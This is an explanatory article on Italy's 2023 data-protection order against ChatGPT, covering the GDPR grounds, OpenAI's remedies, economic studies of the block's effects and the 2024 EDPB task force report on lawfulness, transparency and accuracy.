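# Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT and the response of European data-protection authorities

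## Why Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante announced the order the next day, and that evening OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy until 28 April. Italy was the first Western country to take such a step, according to The Hindu's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. The dispute lasted three years and led to a European task force and a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

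ChatGPT was four months old when the order came. OpenAI had released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" with an English-only interface, and had added a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. By March the service had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the authority's own case. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had not expected nearly so many users.

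### What European law required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs the use of personal data in the European Union. Meyer (2023) explained in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy* that personal data are any data that one can connect with an identifiable individual. They include public information, such as a name in an online newspaper. Processing means nearly anything an organisation does with such data, from collecting them to deleting them. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In this case, the controller was OpenAI.

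A controller also needs a legal basis, meaning at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, the public interest, or the controller's legitimate interest. Legitimate interest permits processing without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The controller must choose its basis before it starts processing data and tell people which one it is.

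Data-protection rules are difficult to apply to the way companies build chatbots. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from a large amount of text to predict what words come next. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the text for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. It also said that it could not exclude personal information from the start, because the model needs some of it to learn how language works. OpenAI therefore processed the data of many people who had never used ChatGPT. The Garante said that the people affected could include the whole Italian population.

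OpenAI was a Californian company, so the first question was whether European law applied to it. Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside. OpenAI later argued that it met this condition only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and begun to use it as a service. The Garante replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and it inferred that intention from the website being free, easy to use and open to the whole world. It also pointed out that OpenAI's lawyers had started on the European paperwork by 11 January 2023, which suggests the company thought the law concerned it.

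Italy's authority could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. Under the one-stop-shop, a company with an EU establishment deals with a single lead authority for cross-border processing, in the country of its main or only establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment until 15 February 2024, when its Irish subsidiary took over its European users. Before then it had only a designated representative, which does not count as an establishment, so Article 55 made each national authority competent on its own territory. Scudiero (2023) concluded in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that any of the 27 member states' authorities could have done what Italy did, without coordinating with the others.

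### The bug of 20 March

The Garante opened its investigation after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Some users had seen the titles of a stranger's conversations in the sidebar that lists their own past conversations. The first message of a new conversation may have been visible too.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how the leak happened. The company kept user information in a faster temporary store to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached that store through a shared pool of connections, each of which worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could pick it up, even if it belonged to someone else. Usually this produced an error, but sometimes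 the stray data matched the type requested, and a user saw another user's information. The flaw was in an open-source library, but it became a real problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

The exposure of payment data was more serious. For nine hours, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who opened the subscription page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI said that full card numbers were never exposed, that the fault may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, and that it believed extremely few subscribers' data had actually been seen. The breach may have affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI reported it to the Irish authority but not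 to the Garante, which later fined the company partly for this omission.

The breach was small, and the Garante later rated it low in severity. Its main effect was to draw the Garante's attention to ChatGPT. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, which reproduces the Garante's press release in English, mentions the breach near the top, but the order itself does not mention it.

### The four grounds

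The order is about a page long. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023 (Google Translate VS GPT-4)* shows two machine translations of it side by side, and in both the case against OpenAI takes up five sentences. They end with an unqualified finding that the processing "is in violation of" Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR, although the investigation had barely begun. The reasoning is in the 2024 decision, which assessed the state of affairs on 30 March 2023. The Garante wrote that decision nineteen months later, after receiving OpenAI's replies, so it is better evidence of what the authority came to think than of what anyone there had worked out on the day of the order.

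The president of the Garante first objected that OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected. Article 13 requires a controller to tell people what it does with their data, and Article 5 makes transparency a general principle. Taken literally the finding was wrong, since OpenAI had a privacy policy, updated on 14 March. The later version of the charge is more careful. The policy existed only in English, and the sign-up page placed the link where a new user could not read it before entering personal details. It covered only the data that OpenAI gathered from users, and people whose data came from the web got nothing. Users, for their part, learned that OpenAI might use their data to "improve" its services, and the Garante thought no ordinary reader would take this to mean training a language model. OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170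 posts, papers and notices since 2016. That is a poor answer for someone who has never heard of the company and has no reason to go looking. (The order has a gap of its own here: Article 13 deals with data collected from the person directly, while data taken from elsewhere fall under Article 14, which the president did not cite.)

The lack of a legal basis for training under Article 6 was the ground with the widest reach, because every developer that trains on web text faces the same question. The order cited "the absence of a suitable legal basis" for collecting personal data and training on them. The Garante's president did not specify whether OpenAI had failed to choose a basis or whether none of the six could ever justify such training, which would have made large language models close to illegal in Europe. In its 2024 decision, the Garante took the narrower view that OpenAI could not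 show it had chosen a basis before launching ChatGPT, as Article 6 and the duty in Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance require. OpenAI's evidence was a first draft of an assessment dated 24 February 2023 and a mention of its legitimate interests in the privacy policy of 14 March, both of which came after the launch. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest is a sufficient basis for training.

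The president also objected that ChatGPT's answers do not always match the facts, and reasoned that OpenAI was therefore processing inaccurate data. Language models sometimes make false statements about real people, and Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is not. Meyer called this a novel legal hurdle for generative AI, and lawyers disagreed about this ground more than any other. OpenAI argued that it had warned users about errors in a pop-up since launch, that no language model can be fully accurate, and that anyone could write in to ask for a correction. If it could not correct the model, it said, it would block the person's details from appearing in answers. In 2024 the Garante said the question was far from resolved and passed it to Ireland as well.

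The last ground was that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over and asked those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The order cites Article 8, on children's consent to online services, and Article 25, which requires a controller to build data protection into the design of a service. The president wrote that, without a filter, children under 13 were exposed to answers quite unsuited to their development. OpenAI objected that Article 8 applies only where consent is the legal basis, which it was not. The Garante accepted this in 2024 but still relied on Article 25. Scudiero noted that Italian law sets the age of digital consent at 14, not 13, and that no company had yet found a satisfactory way to check a child's age online. The Garante had imposed a similar block on TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it when the company promised stronger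 age checks. In February 2023 it had also acted against the chatbot app Replika, partly to protect minors, according to The Verge's *Italy bans chatgpt over data privacy laws*.

Because OpenAI had no age check and could not tell children from adults, the president concluded that the order had to cover the data of everyone in Italy. He added that the other violations, taken together, also required an order this broad.

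Lewis Silkin's *ChatGPT silenced by the Garante* (2023) describes an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Italy's order came days after the letter, but its grounds were privacy and the protection of minors, not catastrophic risk.

### An emergency measure by one man

The Garante ordinarily decides as a board of four, but its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. He relied on an internal rule that lets the president act in particularly urgent cases, when there is no time to convene the board. Such a measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next available meeting, which must be held within thirty days.

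Stanzione acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", as quoted in Sakimura's annotated copy of the order. He chose a temporary limitation for the duration of the investigation. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. The company could appeal to an Italian court within thirty days, or sixty if it was resident abroad.

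The limitation on processing took effect immediately, and OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done about it and to answer the accusations. Press reports, including Meyer's, often misread this as 20 days to comply. Defying the order could bring a criminal penalty under Italian law and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI documents seen by Meyer's magazine, Fortune, projected revenue of under $30 million for 2022, so €20 million was the higher limit.

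### From a limit on processing to a block

The Garante did not order OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline or instruct internet providers to cut access. On 31 March the Associated Press (2023) reported that it was unclear how Italy would block the service nationwide. Casilli, in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, recalls that Italians could still use ChatGPT after the announcement, until OpenAI acted that evening.

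OpenAI said it had closed ChatGPT in Italy itself, under instruction. Search Engine Journal's *Exploring Italy’s ChatGPT Ban And Its Potential Impact* quotes its message to customers, which said it had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy at the request of the Italian Garante". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company deferred to the Italian government and had "ceased offering ChatGPT in Italy", "though we think we are following all privacy laws". Telangana Today carried both that message and the company's promise to refund everyone in Italy who had bought a Plus subscription in March. Altman was wrong to name the government, because the Garante is independent of it. "At the request of" is also slightly loose, but OpenAI processed people's data whenever they typed a question in Italy, so it is hard to see how it could have obeyed the order and kept the service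 open.

Carlo Blengino, a lawyer in Turin, made this argument two days later in the Nexa mailing list's *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a discussion among Italian specialists in internet law and computing. He wrote that blocking Italy was the first thing he would have advised and probably the only thing OpenAI could do short of shutting ChatGPT down worldwide. But he noted that the block met only half of the order. The order limited the processing of data about everyone in Italy, including data already in the training set, and Blengino could not imagine how anyone would find and freeze only the facts about people living in Italy in the archives of American newspapers. Meyer similarly questioned whether ChatGPT was still allowed to give a user in another country information about an Italian. The block resolved neither problem. It also did not keep out every user in Italy, since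 one participant in the Nexa discussion reported that he was still using ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

### The first objections

Within hours, on 31 March, the lawyer Wery (2023) criticised the decision in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* as hasty and poorly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR. He considered a total ban disproportionate to the faults in OpenAI's privacy notice. Blengino also found the decision poorly reasoned. He pointed out that an information notice did exist, and he took the Garante's objection about accuracy as a sign that it had misunderstood what kind of service ChatGPT is.

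His sharpest complaint was that the order gives no reason for the president to act alone, which is allowed only when there is no time to call the board. ChatGPT had been public for four months. A list member who signed as Antonio (2023) suggested that the breach of 20 March was the likely reason, but OpenAI had fixed the bug behind it on the day it was found. Maurizio Borghi of the University of Turin offered a better defence on the Nexa mailing list (2023). He argued that OpenAI was processing millions of items of personal data without a legal basis, while ChatGPT was systematically producing false statements about people. In his view, the false statements rule out legitimate interest as a basis, and the resulting violation is grave enough to justify an emergency measure. This is a serious argument for acting, but it doesn't explain why the four board members could not meet first. The whole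 board joined a video call with OpenAI's leadership on 5 April, six days after the order.

Others on the list thought both sides had overreacted. One participant would have first asked for clarification and warned the public. Meyer, too, found it unusual for a European privacy regulator to impose a ban and open an investigation at the same time.

Blengino also objected that Italy had acted without its European counterparts, which left it with little leverage because OpenAI had no office in the EU and could have ignored the order. The Garante was not legally required to consult anyone, because OpenAI had no lead authority in the EU. Scudiero accepted this but hoped other countries would not follow one by one, since they all faced the same problem.

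On Sunday 2 April, Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, called the block excessive. The Italian commentary site Terzogiornale mocked Salvini, the newspaper la Repubblica and technology enthusiasts for rushing to protect ChatGPT's owners from the rules.

The Garante replied on 6 April, the day after the video call in which Altman took part. Finyear's *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban* reports that the Garante said it did not intend to slow AI development, but that companies had to respect the rules protecting the personal data of Italians and Europeans. On the call, OpenAI had promised to be more open about how it handles data and checks ages. In letters of 6 and 7 April, it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The board still ratified the order on 8 April. Three days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*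 (2023), the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month.

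## ChatGPT's return on 28 April 2023 and the measured effects of the block

In decision no. 114 of 11 April 2023, the board of the Garante set nine conditions for OpenAI. Seven were due by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend its order of 30 March once OpenAI met them. The other two, an information campaign and a plan for verifying users' ages, were due by 15 May and 31 May respectively, so ChatGPT could return to Italy before OpenAI had done either. The Garante issued all nine as orders under Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR, which lets an authority make a company bring its data processing into line with the law, so they bound OpenAI whether or not it reopened the service. The investigation continued, and the board kept the power to intervene again if OpenAI implemented the measures poorly.

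On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante in writing that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back the same day. The Garante welcomed the changes but still called for age verification and the campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The table lists each condition with OpenAI's response, as the Garante recorded it in its 2024 decision.

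| What the Garante required | Due | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training, with help-centre pages |
| A tool for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put up a form for objections and deletion requests, plus an email address |
| A tool for correcting false personal data, or deleting it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction; took requests through the same form and address |
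| A link to the notice before sign-up, and again at existing users' first return | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| Consent or legitimate interest, in place of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| An opt-out from training on one's own conversations | 30 April | Put up an opt-out form |
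| An age gate excluding anyone who declares an age under 18 | 30 April | Refused under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared parental consent |
| A plan for age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Listed five options on 31 May; chose the company Yoti on 29 September |
| A non-promotional campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran an interview and newspaper notices without prior agreement |

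### Where the response differed

The Garante had a practical reason for demanding that OpenAI stop using contract as a legal basis. A contract justifies only the processing needed to deliver what the customer signed up for, and ChatGPT can answer a question without OpenAI using that question to train a later model. Article 21 of the GDPR also gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest, but not when it relies on a contract, which is why OpenAI offered an opt-out form. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, explains that the board reserved the power to review OpenAI's choice of legal basis.

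This condition covered only users' data. Twelve days earlier, the president had found no suitable legal basis for using text taken from the web. For that text, the board now asked for a notice and a way to object, and did not tell OpenAI which legal basis to use. This was a considerable retreat, but it seems sensible, because ChatGPT probably could not have reopened without a new model if the board had held to the order's finding.

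OpenAI offered least on correcting false statements about people. It told the Garante that its research was continuing and that people could send in requests, which left deletion as the only remedy with a working procedure. The Garante's condition allowed deletion where correction was impossible, and correction is hard because a language model has no file on each person that an engineer could edit. Still, someone about whom ChatGPT had said something false could ask to be removed from its answers but had no assurance that the statement would be corrected.

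The age gate differed more clearly from what the Garante had asked for, which was a gate that would turn away all minors. The Garante's press release said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were adults, but OpenAI also let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante wanted this rule for the later age-verification system, and it did not reinstate the order over the difference. Under either rule, a younger child could get past the gate by entering an earlier year of birth.

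In other respects OpenAI did more than it had to. The Garante had asked for the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI gave the objection form to users across Europe, and the Garante said in a statement quoted by Blitz Quotidiano that some of the new information and tools also reached people outside Europe. Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that the new information page also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data appear in its public training sources.

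### From a declared age to a checked one

OpenAI met the 31 May deadline with a list of possible ways to verify age: an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID), AI tools, a credit-card check combined with another measure, or questions designed to confirm a parent's consent. It pointed out that Europe had no common position on age verification. The Garante answered on 22 June that OpenAI had to choose the method itself and had until September.

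On 29 September, a day before the system was supposed to start, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti, a certified age-checking company that would pass no user data back to OpenAI. Users would be able to prove their age in three ways. They could register an identity document and a photograph once in Yoti's app, then scan a QR code on OpenAI's page. They could take a selfie, from which Yoti's software would estimate their age. Or they could scan a document and take a selfie for Yoti to compare with it. Italians in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Age verification issue* also mention a credit card option, which was not among these three, and mostly complain that neither it nor the face check worked.

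The selfie was the easiest of these options and the least exact. OpenAI gave its average error as 1.79 years, so some estimates were off by more. Such software can tell an eight-year-old from an adult, but it will often judge a twelve-year-old to be 13 or older. On 6 October the Garante sent OpenAI further questions about the scheme.

OpenAI has since changed its age-verification supplier. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, it now verifies age in Italy through a company called Persona, using a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software, introduced in January 2026, that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18.

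### The campaign that the Garante rejected

The information campaign was meant to tell Italians who had no reason to visit OpenAI's website that the company had probably collected their data for training, and that they could have it deleted. On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had complied. La Repubblica's business supplement had carried an interview that day with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI had bought space for educational material in the print editions of la Repubblica and La Stampa. It had also put up a web page, and it proposed to make a video with the Garante for release through the authority's channels.

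The Garante replied on 18 May, strongly objecting that OpenAI had agreed none of this with it beforehand, and asked for a new plan by the next day. OpenAI obtained more time and on 23 May offered messages on national television and radio explaining how it trained ChatGPT, that training involved personal data, and how people could exercise their rights. On 22 June the Garante dismissed this plan too. It said it had too little information to judge the social-media plans, and that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

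A one-day deadline for a national media plan was unreasonable. But two newspapers and a web page could not satisfy the condition, which named radio, television, newspapers and the internet and required prior agreement on the content. The campaign accounted for part of the 2024 fine.

### The "50%" fall in developers' output

Several groups of economists treated the block as a rare natural experiment, because a widely used tool disappeared from one country overnight, for reasons unrelated to the economy, and later returned. They measured how some activity changed in Italy after 31 March and subtracted the change over the same days in similar European countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of losing ChatGPT if the activity would otherwise have moved in parallel in Italy and the other countries.

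Most of this work uses data from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, which records the time of every public action. None of the researchers could see which developers had been using ChatGPT, so they estimated effects on all Italian developers, whether or not they used it. The findings also concern the models of early 2023, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and only subscribers had GPT-4. They are poor evidence of how a similar block would affect people using today's far more capable systems.

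The first and best-known figure comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a draft finished while the block was still in force. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured output narrowly, by whether a developer published a release, a packaged version of a program ready for others to install, on a given day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the average chance was only 0.024, and the block halved it, to 0.012. The sample included about 960 such developers in Italy, so over two days the whole effect was about 23 cases in which a developer would have published a release but did not.

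The same developers showed no significant change in their total activity or in two broader measures of coding work. Developers without a listed organisation showed no significant change in any of the four measures. Over the next three working days, the effect on releases shrank to 0.003 and was no longer statistically significant. Only one of Kreitmeir and Raschky's eight estimates for the first two days was therefore significant, and one chance result among eight would not be very surprising. However, a placebo check on GitHub activities that ChatGPT does not help with found an effect of roughly zero, as expected.

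### Getting around the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that the fall was brief because developers had spent two days finding a way to regain access. As evidence, they compared Google searches about VPNs in Italy with those in a weighted combination of other EU countries. Searches were 52.2 percentage points higher in Italy on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, and averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these figures do not measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

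The draft also covers Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of relays. Use of Tor's ordinary relays barely changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted relays that are harder for websites to recognise and block, rose by about 9.4% over the week. This rise is consistent with people trying to reach ChatGPT, though nobody had daily figures on actual VPN use. Many employers also forbid such tools on their networks.

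### The revised result and its rival

In June 2024 the two economists replaced the draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the draft's main finding. They used data on 36,358 developers, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. Instead of looking at releases alone, they measured whether a developer did any of several productive things that day, including releasing software, submitting code or closing a reported issue. Across all developers, the block had no significant effect on this measure.

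Developers whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the study's less experienced group, became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, after which the effect faded, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, a fairly routine task. Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.0077 from an average of 0.0198, a result of borderline statistical significance.

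Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT gave novices faulty code that they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and readers missed those errors 39% of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, and the effect itself may be partly noise. When they ran the same test on the week before the block, their measure of accepted code fell by 0.007 in Italy although nothing had happened, compared with the rise of 0.012 among novices that they attribute to the block.

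Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after it. Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, code submissions and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower during the block. The loss was among the newest quarter of users, whose output dropped by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant loss in output. Developers in Italy also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result is statistically weak.

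Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timescale, arguing that software takes weeks of design, testing and revision, so four days are too short to show what a tool contributes. That is a good reason to prefer their study as a measure of the whole block, but it cannot fully explain the disagreement. Their own weekly estimates already show a fall of 7.9% in the first week, 1 to 7 April, compared with the last week of March. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect and a gain for novices over almost exactly the same days.

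So differences in method must account for some of the gap. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week, which gives heavy users more influence. A drop from forty submissions to thirty appears only in the second measure. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, on a logarithmic scale, and still found that novices gained. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined "inexperienced" differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. Nobody can tell which of these choices matters most without running both methods on the same data.

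Both teams considered what developers could use instead of ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found losses of 5.2% for projects in languages that Copilot fully supports and 8.5% for projects in languages it does not. They considered these losses similar and concluded that few people had switched.

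Their check on VPNs is less convincing. They re-ran the analysis on the first week alone, assuming that few people had a VPN by then, and got much the same results. But Italian searches for VPNs jumped most on the first working day. If many developers got around the block, both teams probably understated its effects.

### Share prices and analysts

The largest estimate concerns the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 in the rest of the EU and the UK by industry, size and profitability. They classed companies in information and professional services as exposed because ChatGPT could do or speed up work in those industries. During the block, exposed Italian companies underperformed less exposed ones by around 9%, after allowing for the same gap among the matched foreign companies.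 The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

A 9% loss in a company's value is far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. If investors had only been pricing in a temporary loss of output, the shares should have recovered once ChatGPT returned, but they had not done so two months later. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in the long run. This is plausible, but the 9% would then measure fear about future rules, not ChatGPT's usefulness. The calculation also weights companies by market value, so a few large ones could change the result considerably.

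Their evidence on financial analysts has a tighter design. They took 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies, used telephone country codes to identify those based in Italy, and compared them with foreign analysts following the same company, since any news about the company would reach both groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth.

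The version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* shifted its main focus to analysts, and its abstract no longer mentions the 9%. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. The analysts also issued fewer forecasts, and their accuracy fell. Such detectors make mistakes, but the negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted writing, which is hard to explain unless some of them had been relying on ChatGPT.

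## The European task force on ChatGPT and its 2024 report

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's national data-protection authorities coordinate, agreed to create a task force on the service. Several of these authorities were opening their own investigations that spring. OpenAI still had no lead authority, so each country's authority could examine ChatGPT under the same law and reach a different conclusion.

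The EDPB (2023) announced the task force together with a binding decision on Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. Ireland, Meta's lead authority, had drafted a decision, several other authorities had objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute. This procedure is stronger than a task force, but nobody could start it against OpenAI because it begins with a lead authority's draft and OpenAI had no lead authority.

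The minutes, published as the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), describe a group open to any authority for exchanging information and cooperating on "possible enforcement actions". An unnamed official cited in Inquirer Business' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* said the members hoped to align their policies, which would take time, and were not seeking to punish OpenAI. The group as a whole may not have sought punishment, but one of its members was already running the investigation that ended in a €15 million fine.

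The EDPB specified the mandate only on 16 January 2024, a month before Ireland's data-protection authority became OpenAI's lead authority. The task force was to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, help them coordinate their public statements, and "swiftly identify" the issues that needed a common approach. It could not decide cases, order OpenAI to change anything or impose penalties. The national authorities kept those powers, and the task force's views did not bind them.

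### Lawfulness, stage by stage

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, dated 23 May 2024, covers investigations into the period from November 2022 to February 2024. Because those investigations were still open, the task force offered only "preliminary views". It asked readers to treat these views as a "common denominator" among the authorities, according to the Reuters story in ThePrint.

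The task force divided OpenAI's processing into five stages, which the law firm Philip Lee lists as collecting the training data, pre-processing them (including filtering), training, handling prompts and outputs, and training on prompts. A legal basis that holds for one stage can fail for another because the stages affect different people. Someone named on a web page may never have heard of OpenAI, while someone who types a prompt has at least had the chance to read a privacy notice.

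According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, OpenAI relied on legitimate interest both for scraping (the automated copying of web pages) and for training on what users type or upload. The task force treated scraping as the harder case. For prompts, it mainly demanded that OpenAI tell users clearly about the training, and it counted that information as a factor in OpenAI's favour.

### The three-step test, applied to a scraped page

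A controller that relies on legitimate interest must identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. If OpenAI's software copied a local newspaper's report of a road accident, for example, those people would include an injured cyclist named in the report. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explained these steps more fully seven months after the task force's report.

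The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time rather than speculative. This step is easy to pass. The EDPB says that developing a conversational agent to assist users, for example, may qualify.

Necessity is harder to show, because the processing must serve the interest and there must be no less intrusive way of pursuing it. Training a language model does not require this cyclist's name. OpenAI has to argue that it needs an enormous quantity of ordinary text, that such text is full of names, and that removing them all would spoil the model or is not feasible. An authority would then ask whether OpenAI could have collected less text, or removed more personal data from what it collected.

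The balancing step depends heavily on what the cyclist could reasonably expect. The EDPB's list of relevant circumstances includes whether the data were public, where they came from, whether the person has a relationship with the controller, and whether the person knows the data are online. The article was public, which helps OpenAI's case. But the cyclist had no dealings with the company, may not know the article exists, and could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train a chatbot.

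Safeguards can tip this balance, and the task force gave them a "special role". 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) quotes the task force's examples: setting precise criteria for what to collect, excluding certain categories of data, excluding certain sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising scraped personal data before training. OpenAI has to prove that its measures work. If it had skipped local news sites, or replaced names in accident reports before training, its case against the cyclist would be much stronger.

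The cyclist's injury raises a separate problem because it is health data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive matters unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The exception that looks most useful to a scraper covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The task force said that public accessibility alone does not meet this condition, and in this example the newspaper, not the cyclist, published the injury.

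The task force accepted that nobody can examine every scraped page. It advised filtering out sensitive data both during and after collection, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. This is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves a legal gap because any filter will miss some sensitive data across billions of pages. Article 9 has no stated tolerance for what the filter misses, and the task force did not specify how good a filter has to be.

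### Fairness, transparency and accuracy

On fairness, the task force considered the common clause in terms of service that makes users responsible for what they type. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter about a neighbour's illness gives OpenAI the neighbour's data without the neighbour's consent. The task force held that OpenAI remains responsible for complying with the GDPR and cannot pass that risk to users by contract. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* treats this as essentially a ban on such clauses. It seems better to read the position more narrowly, as allowing OpenAI to ask users not to enter other people's data but not to use the clause as a defence when they do.

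The task force was more lenient about transparency. Article 14, which covers data not collected directly from the person, exempts a controller from informing people where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Verdict quotes the task force's view that with scraping it is "usually not practicable or possible to inform each data subject". Among other conditions, the controller must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The media campaign that the Garante had demanded a year earlier makes most sense as a measure of this kind. The exemption does not cover prompts, so OpenAI must tell users if it trains on what they type.

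The task force was firmest on accuracy. It acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not to supply facts, and that a probabilistic system will sometimes produce biased or invented text. But users are likely to take the output as fact, including claims about real people, so OpenAI must warn them explicitly that a text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up" (quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*). The task force added that such warnings are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle.

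The task force's position rejects part of OpenAI's defence in Italy, which cited the pop-up warning ChatGPT had shown since launch. A warning tells readers to be careful but does nothing for the person a false statement describes. The task force did not, however, set a standard that OpenAI could meet. The GDPR requires every reasonable step towards accuracy, not perfection, so the dispute is about what is reasonable for a system that nobody can make fully accurate. The authorities could have set an acceptable error rate, or required OpenAI to block false statements once someone reports them or to look facts up before answering questions about people, but they chose none of these.

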